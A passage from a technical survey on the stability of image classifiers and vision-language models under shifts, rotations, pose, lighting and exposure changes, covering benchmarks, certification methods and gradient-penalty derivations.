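Bilinear interpolation is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the two shifts and the angle. Engstrom and colleagues ran this search for 200 steps from a random start. It reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 62.69%, while the grid search reduced it to 2.80%. Trying ten random combinations of shifts and angle per image was much more effective than the gradient search, reducing accuracy to 20.13%.

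The reason is the shape of the loss surface. Mądry and colleagues had found that gradient searches from different starting points inside a pixel ball reach similar losses. But when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against shift and angle, they saw many low peaks. A search climbs the nearest peak and stops, often at a shift and angle where the network still classifies the image correctly. They suspect that having so few numbers to adjust makes this worse. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search little direction.

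A weak attack can also rank networks in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, the standard network looks far more stable than the adversarially trained one under gradient search, with 62.69% accuracy against 33.24%, but the adversarially trained network is slightly ahead under grid search. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network has 81.23% accuracy under gradient search and the standard one has 79.84%, but under grid search the adversarially trained network has 1.20% and the standard one has 26.02%.

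### Networks trained against pixel perturbations

Adversarial training in the L-infinity norm clearly reduced stability on MNIST, and the reduction came from shifts. With shifts alone, grid accuracy was 89.80% for the standard network and 34.13% for the adversarially trained one. With rotations alone, the two were about equal, at 70.98% and 72.03%.

The CIFAR-10 result depends on whether the networks are compared by absolute accuracy or by accuracy relative to clean images. Under shifts alone, the adversarially trained network has lower grid accuracy than the standard network (59.02% against 66.17%), but its clean accuracy is also lower. Its grid accuracy is about 74% of its clean accuracy, compared with about 71% for the standard network. Under rotations alone, the ratios are 26% and 27%. Adversarial training therefore lowered this network's accuracy in general but made little difference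 to its stability under shifts or rotations.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. In support, they also found that when they combined pixel perturbations with shifts and rotations, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses. On MNIST, though, accuracy dropped from 26.02% to 1.20%, which is more than independence would explain.

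### Training on shifted and turned images

One remedy is to randomly shift and rotate every training image within the tested range. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this raised grid accuracy by 56 to 70 percentage points. On ImageNet, it raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 32.90%, and clean accuracy fell by 10 points. Under shifts alone, the ImageNet network's grid accuracy fell from 60.42% to 45.72%. Standard ImageNet training already includes random crops, which act as shifts, and removing them cut grid accuracy nearly in half.

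Worst-of-10 training makes ten randomly shifted and rotated versions of an image at each step and trains on the one with the highest loss. This applies the min-max idea of adversarial training to shifts and rotations, using random sampling instead of a gradient search. On ImageNet it reached 52.76% accuracy on the grid with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about six times as long because the network classifies ten versions for every one it learns from.

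Engstrom and colleagues also tried voting at test time, where the network classifies several randomly transformed versions of an image and returns the most common answer. This raised grid accuracy to 56.45% for the ImageNet network with worst-of-10 training, and from 71.15% to 81.52% for the CIFAR-10 network with worst-of-10 training over the wider range. Voting worked less well for networks with standard training. It lowered grid accuracy on MNIST from 26.02% to 18.80%, and on CIFAR-10 it raised grid accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 12.

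### What happens at the border

A shift with black filling removes content on one side and adds a black strip on the other, and either could cause an error. To separate the two effects, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on these padded pictures. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy under shifts alone rose from 66.17% to 83.38%, which suggests that lost content caused many of the earlier errors. But accuracy was still only 6.55% when the grid included rotations as well as shifts, and the ImageNet network did worse with the canvas than without it, at 15.38% on the full grid. Lost content therefore can't be the main explanation for the errors under combined shifts and rotations.

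Networks also adapt to the filling they see in training. After training on random shifts and rotations with black filling, a CIFAR-10 network scored 59.87% on a grid with black filling and 40.55% on a grid with mirrored filling. A network trained with mirrored filling scored 41.46% on the black grid and 53.95% on the mirrored one, and a network trained with both scored 56.95% and 52.60%. Part of the stability gained from augmentation is therefore specific to the filling used in training, so a test with the same filling overstates the network's stability. Small gaps in this comparison mean little, because it lists 8.08% for the standard network with black filling, while the main results list 2.80%.

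How a test handles the image border affects the result even for a shift of one pixel. When Azulay and Weiss moved a cropping window diagonally by one pixel, the top prediction of a ResNet-50 changed for 6.1% of images. When they instead shrank the picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the prediction changed for 20%. For another publicly available ResNet-50, the rates were 14% with cropping and 29% with the black background. Part of the increase may occur because a small picture on a black background is unlike most training images, but the picture loses no content when it moves.

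How a network handles the image border also affects its stability to shifts. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) changed how convolutional layers treat the edge of the image and compared predictions for pairs of diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. The consistency of these predictions rose by up to 2.49 percentage points.

### Wrap-around and real camera movement

When an image shifts, the output of a convolution shifts by the same amount, because the same filter is applied at every position. Azulay and Weiss trace much of the instability to subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some positions. For example, if a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre, a layer that keeps only even positions loses the response when the eye is on an odd pixel. In one network they studied, the layers together subsample by a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact stability holds for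 only one in 3,600 possible shifts. When they trained a classifier on the early layers, a one-pixel shift changed its prediction less than 5% of the time, and predictions changed more often when the classifier used deeper layers.

Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive sampling removes this problem for whole-pixel shifts with wrap-around, where no content enters or leaves the picture. When a camera turns, content does enter and leave. Shifman and Weiss imitated this by sliding a 224×224-pixel window across a 256×256-pixel photograph. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside every window, and tested both a random slide and the worst-case slide.

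| Network | Class changes, random slide of 1 pixel | Class changes, worst slide of 1 pixel | Class changes, worst slide of up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| Network with a wrap-around guarantee | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

OpenCLIP learned from two billion pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 from a very large set of unlabelled images. The network with the guarantee never changes its answer under wrap-around shifts, but it does under realistic ones, though less often than the others. Shifman and Weiss also report that a one-pixel shift can affect about 40% of images in state-of-the-art models. This figure is for image retrieval, where they asked which of 1,300 pictures of the same class lies closest to the test picture in the network's internal representation. The closest picture can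 change while the predicted class stays the same.

Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel requires interpolation, so the test measures stability to blur as well as to movement. For example, a bilinear shift of half a pixel makes each new pixel the average of two neighbours, which turns black and white stripes one pixel wide into uniform grey. Fractional shifts can also reveal that a guarantee of stability covers only whole-pixel shifts. Besides its own design, *Alias-Free ViT* tested a transformer with adaptive sampling under wrap-around shifts, and found 100% consistency for whole-pixel shifts and 94.0% for half-pixel ones. The choice of test also changed the ranking of the networks. The plain vision transformer was the least stable under sliding windows, but under bilinear shifts it was more stable than three designs that borrow features from convolutional networks.

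### Sequences and video frames

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned the flip count into a benchmark called ImageNet-P. It makes a sequence of more than 30 frames from each test photograph, for ten kinds of gradual change. In one the picture slides by a pixel per frame, and in another it turns. The flip probability is the number of flips divided by the number of neighbouring pairs:

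flip probability = (total flips) / (*m* × (*n* − 1))

for *m* sequences of *n* frames. Dividing this by the flip probability of AlexNet, a network from 2012, gives the flip rate, which allows an average over easy and hard kinds of change.

AlexNet changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 11.01% of the time for sliding pictures and 13.10% for rotating ones. ResNet-50's flip rates, which are relative to AlexNet's, were 44% and 52%, or flip probabilities of about 4.8% and 6.8%. Over 30 steps, its prediction for a sliding picture would change about one and a half times. Flip rate and accuracy measure different things, since VGG-19 flipped slightly less than ResNet-50 on sliding pictures but made more errors on clean photographs (27.6% against 23.9%).

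A defence against L-infinity perturbations produced one of the largest improvements, reducing the average flip probability by 41% on a small version of the benchmark. Other researchers had already shown that adversarial attacks could defeat this defence. The result is an exception to the pattern in the CIFAR-10 grid tests, but flip probability doesn't use the label, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean that the network classified more of the altered pictures correctly.

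Training on similar changes can also improve the score. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's changes but allow random crops, which shift the image much as sliding does. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reported large gains on ImageNet-P and listed its training transformations beside the benchmark's because of this concern.

Video supplies small movements without artificial borders or interpolation. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos and took up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four expert reviewers removed frames that had the wrong label or looked noticeably different from the chosen one. A network got credit for a video only if it classified every remaining frame correctly.

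On the first of Shankar and colleagues' two datasets, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training fell from 67.5% on the chosen frames to 52.5% on the worst ones. Further training on video frames raised both figures, to 80.8% and 65.7%, but left the gap at about 15 points. The accuracy of a network with L-infinity adversarial training fell from 54.3% to 40.8%. The paper reports this drop as 12.4 points, although the two accuracies differ by 13.5. Either way, the gap is slightly smaller than for the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network is less accurate on both the chosen and the worst frames. Shankar and colleagues estimate its advantage at about 3 points over networks with similar clean accuracy.

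### Proofs that cover a whole range

A certificate covers every setting in a range, including those between the points checked by a grid. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. For each pixel, the verifier computes the lowest and highest values that any allowed transformation can produce. It then carries these bounds through the network, layer by layer, to bound the class scores. If the correct class always has the highest score within those bounds, no transformation in the range can cause an error.

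Simple bounds include pictures that no transformation could make, such as one with a pixel at its darkest and its neighbour at its brightest. In a toy network that Ruoss and colleagues work through, the score of the right class lies between −0.375 and 0.875, and the score of the wrong class between −1 and 0. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails, even though the extremes cannot occur together. When the verifier also tracks how the intermediate values depend on one another, it can prove that the right class leads by at least 0.125.

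Their own method covers smooth distortions in which each pixel moves by at most half a pixel. With movement limited to 0.4 pixels, it certified 38% of 100 CIFAR-10 images for one network when neighbouring pixels could move independently, and 69% when they had to move almost together. Rotations need specialised methods because they move pixels far from the centre a long way. A 5-degree turn moves a pixel at the side of a 28-pixel-wide digit image by about 1.2 pixels.

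These are deterministic guarantees for the network itself. Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee for a modified classifier, which takes a vote over many random versions of the image. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no transformation within a certain range can overturn the vote. Interpolation complicates the proof for rotations, as Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) explain in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 30, so the proof has to bound the difference. *TSS* (2020) produced the first such certificates for ImageNet, with a 0.1% chance of error allowed. Certified accuracy counts only images that the classifier gets right and the method can certify, so it is a lower bound on true worst-case accuracy. Grid accuracy is an upper bound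 for the same classifier and range.

To make classifiers stable under small realistic shifts, Shifman and Weiss score every crop of a fixed size within the image and pass only the highest-scoring one to the network. If the image has *n* pixels on a side and the crop *k*, then the image and its one-pixel shifts contain (*n* − *k* + 3)² different crops, of which (*n* − *k* − 1)² appear in every version. If the highest-scoring of all these crops appears in every version, the network always receives the same input, so its output is guaranteed not to change. With *n* = 256 and *k* = 150, this happens for about 93% of images if the best crop is equally likely to lie anywhere. In their experiments with DINOv2, the method reduced the share of images whose predicted class changed under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.2%, but accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.43%.

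Certified ranges remain narrow in 2026. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested networks from a verification competition on in-plane rotations of 0 to 5 degrees, with the exposed areas filled in black. It certified 61% of the MNIST cases, 69% of the CIFAR-10 cases and none of the traffic-sign cases. Across all the transformations tested, the verifier timed out 178 times on traffic signs, so a missing certificate does not always mean that an error exists. When the camera tilted up or down by at most 5 degrees, it certified only 5% of the MNIST cases and 10% of the CIFAR-10 cases. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses GPUs to speed up the computation for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and reports tighter results than earlier tools.

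### Measurements on recent models

Recent studies of large models often test whether a model can recognise a rotation, which is different from whether it assigns the same class to an image after rotation. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models that handle both images and text can name the angle of a rotated photograph. A model could fail this test and still classify every rotated cat as a cat. A representation that was perfectly stable under rotation would contain no information about the angle.

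*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) shows a model two images and asks whether one is a rotation of the other. With printed letters in Times New Roman, GPT-5.2 recognised 53.42% of the true rotations and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 78.63%. With handwritten characters from 50 scripts, GPT-5.2 recognised 70.19% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.10%. Both models almost always answered correctly when the two characters were different, so most of their errors were mistaking a rotated character for a different one. This resembles a failure of in-class stability, but the test asks the model to compare the images, and it might give both the same name if asked to read them separately.

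*What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 could label each region of a photograph. The score measures overlap with the correct regions, and 1 is perfect. It was 0.762 on unaltered images and 0.760 after a wrap-around shift, but fell to 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation and 0.476 after a top-to-bottom flip. The rotation was far beyond the 30-degree limit of the 2017 grid, and the wrap-around shift did not create a realistic border.

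## Measuring stability to pose, lighting and background

A photograph of a chair from the front contains almost no information about its back, so no formula on the pixels can produce the view from behind. A program can brighten every pixel by the same factor, but when a lamp moves, the new shadows and highlights depend on the shape and material of everything in the scene. To change the background, a program must first separate the object from its surroundings. A tester therefore has to render the new image from a 3D model, take another photograph, or use an image generator. The tester must also check that the new image still shows the original class, since a mug seen from directly below could be almost any round object.

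### Rendered objects in random poses

A renderer computes a picture from a description of a scene, which lists the object's surface and texture, the background, the camera and the lights. A tester can change one of these and keep the rest fixed. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, changed only the pose, which six numbers describe. Three are angles of rotation (yaw, pitch and roll), and three give the object's position (across, up and down, and in depth). Each point *v* on the object's surface moves to

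*v′* = *R*₁*R*₂*R*₃*v* + *t*

where *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ are the rotations and *t* is the movement.

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, all from ImageNet classes found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network that classified 77.45% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. It scored 83.23% on 36 ordinary views of each rendered object, so it could recognise the renders in ordinary poses. They then drew poses at random, allowing any rotation and any position that kept the object's centre in the frame. For the median object, the network classified only 3.09% of these poses correctly.

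Some of the errors behind that figure are probably due to objects looking small rather than to rotation, since most of the correct answers came from poses close to the camera. Some of the images may also have no clear right answer, and Alcorn and colleagues themselves call the task of classifying an arbitrary pose ill-posed. But the network misclassified objects in real photographs as well as in renders. The researchers found these photographs online and reproduced the poses with their 3D models.

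A further experiment measured stability more directly. For each object, it started from 100 poses that the network had classified correctly, and gave one of the six numbers 100 new random values while keeping the others fixed. The table gives medians.

| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Position across | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Position up and down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
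| Depth | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's area in the frame |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

These starting poses were the few random ones that the network classified correctly, so many may have been close to an error. Ordinary upright views could be more stable.

Alcorn and colleagues' data only weakly support two of their other conclusions. The first is that misclassified poses transfer between networks. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so there was hardly any room for a difference. The second is that lighting matters little, because accuracy typically differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark scenes. Accuracy was already near 3%, so the experiment could not have revealed a large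 drop.

Later networks do much better on random poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks with very large training sets were "quite robust" to them. One of these, an EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, failed on 14.5% of random poses. The 2018 study used different objects and a different range of poses, so the two failure rates are not directly comparable.

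When objects are shown in random poses, someone needs to check that the labels still hold. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) added this check in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* by testing people on the same images as the networks. They rendered 51 kinds of object upright and in rotated poses, and gave a choice of two names for each image. With unlimited time, people chose the right name for 98.9% of the rotated images, so the class was still recognisable. Five vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones, where guessing would score 50%.

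Nearly half of the rotated images were included because the EfficientNet had failed on them, which makes the test harder for similar networks. On the other rotated images, the five networks averaged 80.0%. They scored between 91.1% and 100% on images rotated 10 degrees from upright. This suggests that the small angles in the table above do not apply to ordinary views, although choosing between two names is easier than among a thousand.

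Models that handle both images and text varied widely on the rotated images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, which is close to the human score. Ollikka and colleagues could not determine why Gemini did so well. The model may have compared the image with each of the two names, as a person can, or its training data may have differed.

### Searching the training range

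A network may fail these tests because a pose is unfamiliar, since people usually photograph buses upright. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) removed this difference between training and test images by rendering both under the same rules. The paper has also circulated as *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search*.

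They took 40 3D models from each of 11 classes and rendered each model 1,000 times. For every image, they drew the camera's distance uniformly between 0.5 and 8 units and its direction uniformly over a sphere. They also randomised its aim point, tilt and field of view. Between one and four lamps lit the object, each with a random position, aim, size and colour. All objects had the same plain material and the background never changed, so neither indicated the class.

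The first test set used fresh draws with the same 3D models as the training set, so it matched the training set exactly in shape, camera and lighting. The second used ten new models per class, so it matched only in camera and lighting. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, classified 75% of the first set and 70% of the second correctly.

Madan and colleagues then searched for errors near images that a network had classified correctly. The search draws a group of camera settings close to the original, renders them, and ranks them by the probability the network gives to the right class. It draws the next group around the settings with the lowest probability, and stops at an error or after 15 rounds. Every setting must stay within the training range. The search needs no gradient, so it avoids the trouble that gradient searches had with shifts and rotations.

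For ResNet-18, this search found errors from 71% of its starting images, changing the camera position by an average of 1.83% of the full range. Because the model had already misclassified some images, it classified only about a fifth of all images correctly both before and after the search. When the search changed the lamps instead, it succeeded 42% of the time, with an average change of 6.52%. A vision transformer did worse, at 85% for the camera and 65% for the lamps. The design by Chaman and Dokmanić, which guarantees stability to whole-pixel wrap-around shifts, still failed in 53% of cases for the camera and 25% for the lamps. Moving the camera changes the perspective as well as the object's place in the frame, and the guarantee does not cover changes in perspective.

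Even when the training and test distributions match, a network can fail on a test image because it has seen nothing close to that combination of camera and lights. Describing a scene with one to four lamps takes between 21 and 54 numbers, so 1,000 images per object cover the possible scenes very sparsely. Madan and colleagues illustrate the problem by training a network to separate two groups of random points. When they raised the number of dimensions from 20 to 100, the network needed almost 100 times as many training points before it began to withstand the search.

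### Separating the factors

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, measured how much each kind of change affects image classifiers. They rendered 50 objects from each of 54 classes on photographic backgrounds, producing about 7 million images. They varied the object's pose, position and size, the background, and the colour of the light. Each factor had a standard value, such as an upright pose. In some images only one factor differed from its standard value, and in others two or all five did.

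They trained 11 pretrained models further on the objects in their standard setting, once by retraining the whole network and once by training only a simple classifier on top of its features. They then compared accuracy on new objects in the standard setting with accuracy on the same objects when one factor varied. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Factor | Whole network retrained | Only the final classifier trained |
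|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| Background | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| Size | 20.2 | 22.7 |
| Position | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Colour of light | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the losses for position and colour are small because ordinary training already includes shifted and recoloured copies of images. No simple operation on pixels imitates a new pose. The small loss for light doesn't contradict the high failure rate that Madan and colleagues found, because the loss is an average over changes of colour, while the failure rate comes from a search over the position, aim, size and colour of several lamps.

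They also conclude that retraining the whole network makes it less robust, because the average loss rises from 19.75 to 20.37 points. But accuracy in the standard setting rises too, from 72.26% to 82.71%, so the loss falls as a share of that accuracy, from about 27% to 25%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether one measures the loss in points or as a share of accuracy.

Varied training images helped, but the models needed many of them. Even when half the images of every training object varied, the losses for pose and size were large. When only 5% of the training objects varied in position, the loss on new objects was nearly 40 points, compared with about 5 when none varied. When half of the classes varied, the average gap for the other classes was about 50 points, and only those very similar to the varied classes benefited. One possible reason is that a network can learn to treat an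 unusual pose or position as a sign of the classes that varied in training.

### Photographs taken to order

Tests on rendered images don't show how a network would do on real photographs. Photographs from the internet are a poor test because people tend to photograph objects in typical places and from typical angles, so a classifier can do well by using a kitchen as evidence for a kettle. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes according to random instructions.

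Each instruction specified an object, one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object and stayed on screen while the worker took the picture. Workers could match the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees. They never saw an example of the object, because seeing one might have led them to choose similar objects.

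Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, in 313 classes. They checked every image by hand and removed only those that clearly broke the rules, such as photographs taken in the wrong room or pictures of screens, because a stricter check would have favoured pictures that are easy for people.

Six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet across the 113 classes that the two datasets share. This comparison cannot show how much of the drop comes from pose, viewpoint or background, because the objects, cameras and rooms also differ. It also does not measure how often a prediction changes when an object is rotated, because most photographs have no matching photograph of the same object in a standard pose.

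Part of the drop may come from how the networks received the images. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises Barbu and colleagues for running the networks on whole scenes with several objects, when such networks learn to name a single object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeats this criticism and proposes cropping each object before classifying it. Barbu and colleagues describe most of their objects as centred and unobstructed, and many of the backgrounds as fairly uncluttered. Even so, a room with several recognisable objects can have more than one reasonable label. Cropping would reduce that problem, but it would also remove much of the background, one of the factors ObjectNet was designed to vary.

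Sequences of views provide images of the same object to compare. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) used two datasets with many views per object to test CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. On CO3D, a set of videos of real objects, CLIP's accuracy was 78.58% for stable viewpoints, where moving the camera slightly has little effect on CLIP's internal features. Accuracy fell to 48.36% for "accidental" viewpoints, which hide the object's 3D shape, as when a camera points straight along a pencil. On ABO, a collection of household products, the right name was among CLIP's first five guesses for 68.74% of stable views but only 3.00% of accidental ones. Accuracy that low may mean that even a person could not name the object from such a view.

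### Generated images and their labels

Image generators can change a photograph without a 3D model or a second visit to the scene. In counterfactual editing, the generator estimates how an image would have looked if one attribute, such as the camera or the weather, had been different. The main risk is that it changes more than the tester asked for. If it smooths away a faint shadow on a lung while imitating a new X-ray scanner, the image may no longer show the disease. In that case, a classifier that labels the image healthy is correct, but the test counts an error. The generator can also add artefacts, such as a strange texture that no real scanner would produce, and these may cause the classifier to fail.

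Madan and colleagues extended their search from renders to ImageNet photographs with a generator that estimates how a scene would look after a small camera movement. The generator sometimes produced blurry images, which they discarded. They say they can't be sure that the remaining images belong to the training distribution, whereas their renderer guaranteed it.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2026) compared generated tests with real changes of scanner and patient group. The generator encodes an X-ray as a list of hidden values, using the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex as extra inputs. It then changes one of these extra inputs, such as the scanner type, and decodes an image from the same hidden values. Keeping those values is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

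For chest X-rays, they trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using images from one scanner or one sex, then tested them on generated images of the other scanner or sex. They also tested the classifiers on real images of that other scanner or sex, from different patients, matched for age group and the share with pneumonia. As a baseline, they made simple changes to the brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur of the original images. A useful test should predict how much each classifier's performance changes on the real images.

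For a change of scanner, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93 with generated images and 0.30 with the best simple change. The figures were 0.85 and about 0.47 for recorded sex, and 0.95 and 0.44 for both together. The simple changes were at a disadvantage, though, because each had one fixed strength, and Stammel and colleagues note that the best strength probably differs between datasets and models.

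The generated tests were less accurate for grading breast density in mammograms. They predicted the direction of the real change in 96% of cases, but the correlation fell to 0.69 and they underestimated the size of the drop. For one scanner, the Senograph 2000D, they were barely more accurate than the best simple change, with an average error of 0.031 on the performance measure compared with 0.033.

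A high correlation also can't establish that each image kept its label. It compares only total scores, so a generator that erased signs of disease could still produce a drop of about the right size. Checking this would require radiologists to label a sample of the edited images. Training the generator also required images from the target scanners, though not their diagnoses, so a hospital could not use this method for a scanner that has produced no images yet.

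### Choosing a method

| | Rendering | Photographs to order | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Often limited by plain materials or backgrounds | High | High when the edit works, but artefacts are possible |
| Control | Exact, for every factor in the scene | Approximate for pose, and none over lighting in ObjectNet | One attribute at a time or several, if the rest really stays the same |
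| Certainty of the label | The object is known, but some views may hide what it is | People check each photograph | Uncertain until people check the edits |
| Coverage | Any number of views, but only of objects with a 3D model | Objects that people own and can move safely | Many existing photographs, but only changes the generator has learned |

None of these methods can cover nearly every combination of conditions, as Engstrom and colleagues could with a grid of shifts and rotations. ObjectNet has 600 combinations of room, camera angle and rotation, but only about 160 photographs per class. Ibrahim and colleagues used a renderer, but for each object they tested only 1,000 of the 146,410 combinations in their grid. Tests of pose, lighting and background therefore rely on sampling or searching, and a network that passes one may still fail on an untested combination.

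Rendering is best for finding which factor causes an error, because the tester can change one thing while keeping the same object. It also allows flip and worst-case measures, which need several versions of one image. Photographs are better for estimating how often a network will fail in use. Generated edits are most useful when neither is practical, such as when testing a classifier would require giving a patient an extra X-ray.

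### Viewpoint and exposure in recent models

Recent work on viewpoint mostly uses tasks other than classification. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether models can mark out the same objects in an image from a new viewpoint. Accuracy generally fell as the viewpoints moved apart. DINOv3, DINOv2 and CLIP held up best, while SigLIP2 and TIPS, which like CLIP were trained on images and text, lost much more accuracy at extreme viewpoints. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asked vision-language models to judge how far a task had progressed by comparing an image with a demonstration. Most did substantially worse when the two came from different camera angles. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step improved its cross-view results only modestly.

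*LOOKS THE SAME, ANSWERS DIFFERENTLY* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, September 2026) tests two leading models on science questions that take several steps of reasoning, with the pictures slightly brightened or darkened. The change was between 0.45 and 0.65 stops, where one stop doubles or halves the light, so brightening multiplied the light by about 1.4 to 1.6. People would barely notice this, but it is well beyond the usual limit on changes to each pixel in adversarial robustness tests. Applying the smallest brightening factor directly to a pixel value of 0.5 would raise it by about 0.18, nearly six times the common limit of 8/255.

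The researchers tried up to 15 random exposures per question and counted an answer flip when the model's final answer differed from its answer to the original picture.

| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Questions with an answer flip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

These are worst-case figures over the exposures tried, so the chance that a given exposure changes the answer is lower. For GPT-5.5, it could be as low as 0.6% if the answer to each affected question changed only once in 15 tries.

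A flip in this task does not imply that the model failed to recognise what the picture shows. Unlike a classifier, which computes all its class scores in one pass, these models write out their reasoning one word or part of a word at a time, so an early difference can lead to another conclusion. In the two smaller models, the texts usually diverged where the two most likely continuations had similar probabilities. Some flips in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may not be due to exposure, because Jung and colleagues could make the output fully repeatable only in models whose weights they had.

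Exposure also had no special effect in the two smaller models, which were also tested with other small changes. On a separate set of similar science questions, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on 42.7% of questions after exposure changes, 44.3% after changes in colour balance and 43.6% after JPEG compression. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 61.9%, 60.6% and 66.4%. This looks more like a general sensitivity to small changes in the input than a particular weakness to lighting.

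A flip is a change from the model's first answer, which may be wrong, so a flip can correct an error. Corrections were the less common outcome in the two smaller models, which were right on only about 30% of the flipped inputs.

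## How a gradient penalty protects against small perturbations

A small perturbation can change a network's answer only if the class scores change steeply near the image. A gradient penalty discourages steep changes by adding a term to the loss that grows with the slope at each training image. One can derive such a term by averaging over random noise or by looking for the worst perturbation in a ball around the image.

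### From random noise to a squared slope

Suppose we add Gaussian noise *ξ* to each training image. Every pixel value receives an independent amount with mean zero and variance *η*². If the noise is small, the loss at the noisy image is approximately

*L*(*x* + *ξ*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + Σ *ξᵢ* · ∂*L*/∂*xᵢ* + ½ Σ *ξᵢξⱼ* · ∂²*L*/∂*xᵢ*∂*xⱼ*

Averaging over the noise removes the first-order term, because each *ξᵢ* is as likely to be positive as negative. Products of noise at two different pixels also average to zero, while *ξᵢ*² averages to *η*². This leaves

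average loss ≈ *L*(*x*) + (*η*²/2) Σ ∂²*L*/∂*xᵢ*²

So far the noise has added only curvature. The squared slope appears when we write the loss in terms of the network's output, as Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, did for the squared error *L* = ½(*y* − *t*)², where *y* is the output and *t* the target. Differentiating twice gives

∂²*L*/∂*xᵢ*² = (∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *t*) · ∂²*y*/∂*xᵢ*²

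If the training error is near zero, *y* − *t* is near zero, so the product of error and curvature drops out and only the squared slope remains. Bishop's own argument is more general. At the minimum of the noisy loss, the output differs from the average target for that input only by an amount of order *η*². Individual errors can therefore be large, as long as they cancel on average. (Bishop prints the dropped term with an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the result.) Training with noise is then equivalent to minimising

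*L*(*x*) + (*η*²/2) Σ (∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*)²

The equivalence requires small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. Dropping the product also makes the penalty usable, because the product has no lower bound and takes a lot of computation.

With cross-entropy and a single output probability *y*, Bishop's penalty divides each squared slope by *y*(1 − *y*), so it penalizes a given slope more where the network is nearly certain. If *y* is also the true probability of the label, this quotient equals the squared gradient of the loss, averaged over the possible labels. This links the noise argument to the common penalty on the squared L2 norm of ∇ₓ*L*. Lin and colleagues apply the same kind of expansion with the Wasserstein distance in place of the Euclidean one.

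### The worst perturbation in a ball

An attacker chooses the perturbation *δ* instead of drawing it at random. To first order, the loss rises by Σ *δᵢ* · ∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*. Inside an L-infinity ball, the FGSM step makes this sum as large as possible, and the resulting increase is

*ε* · Σ |∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*| = *ε* · ‖∇ₓ*L*‖₁

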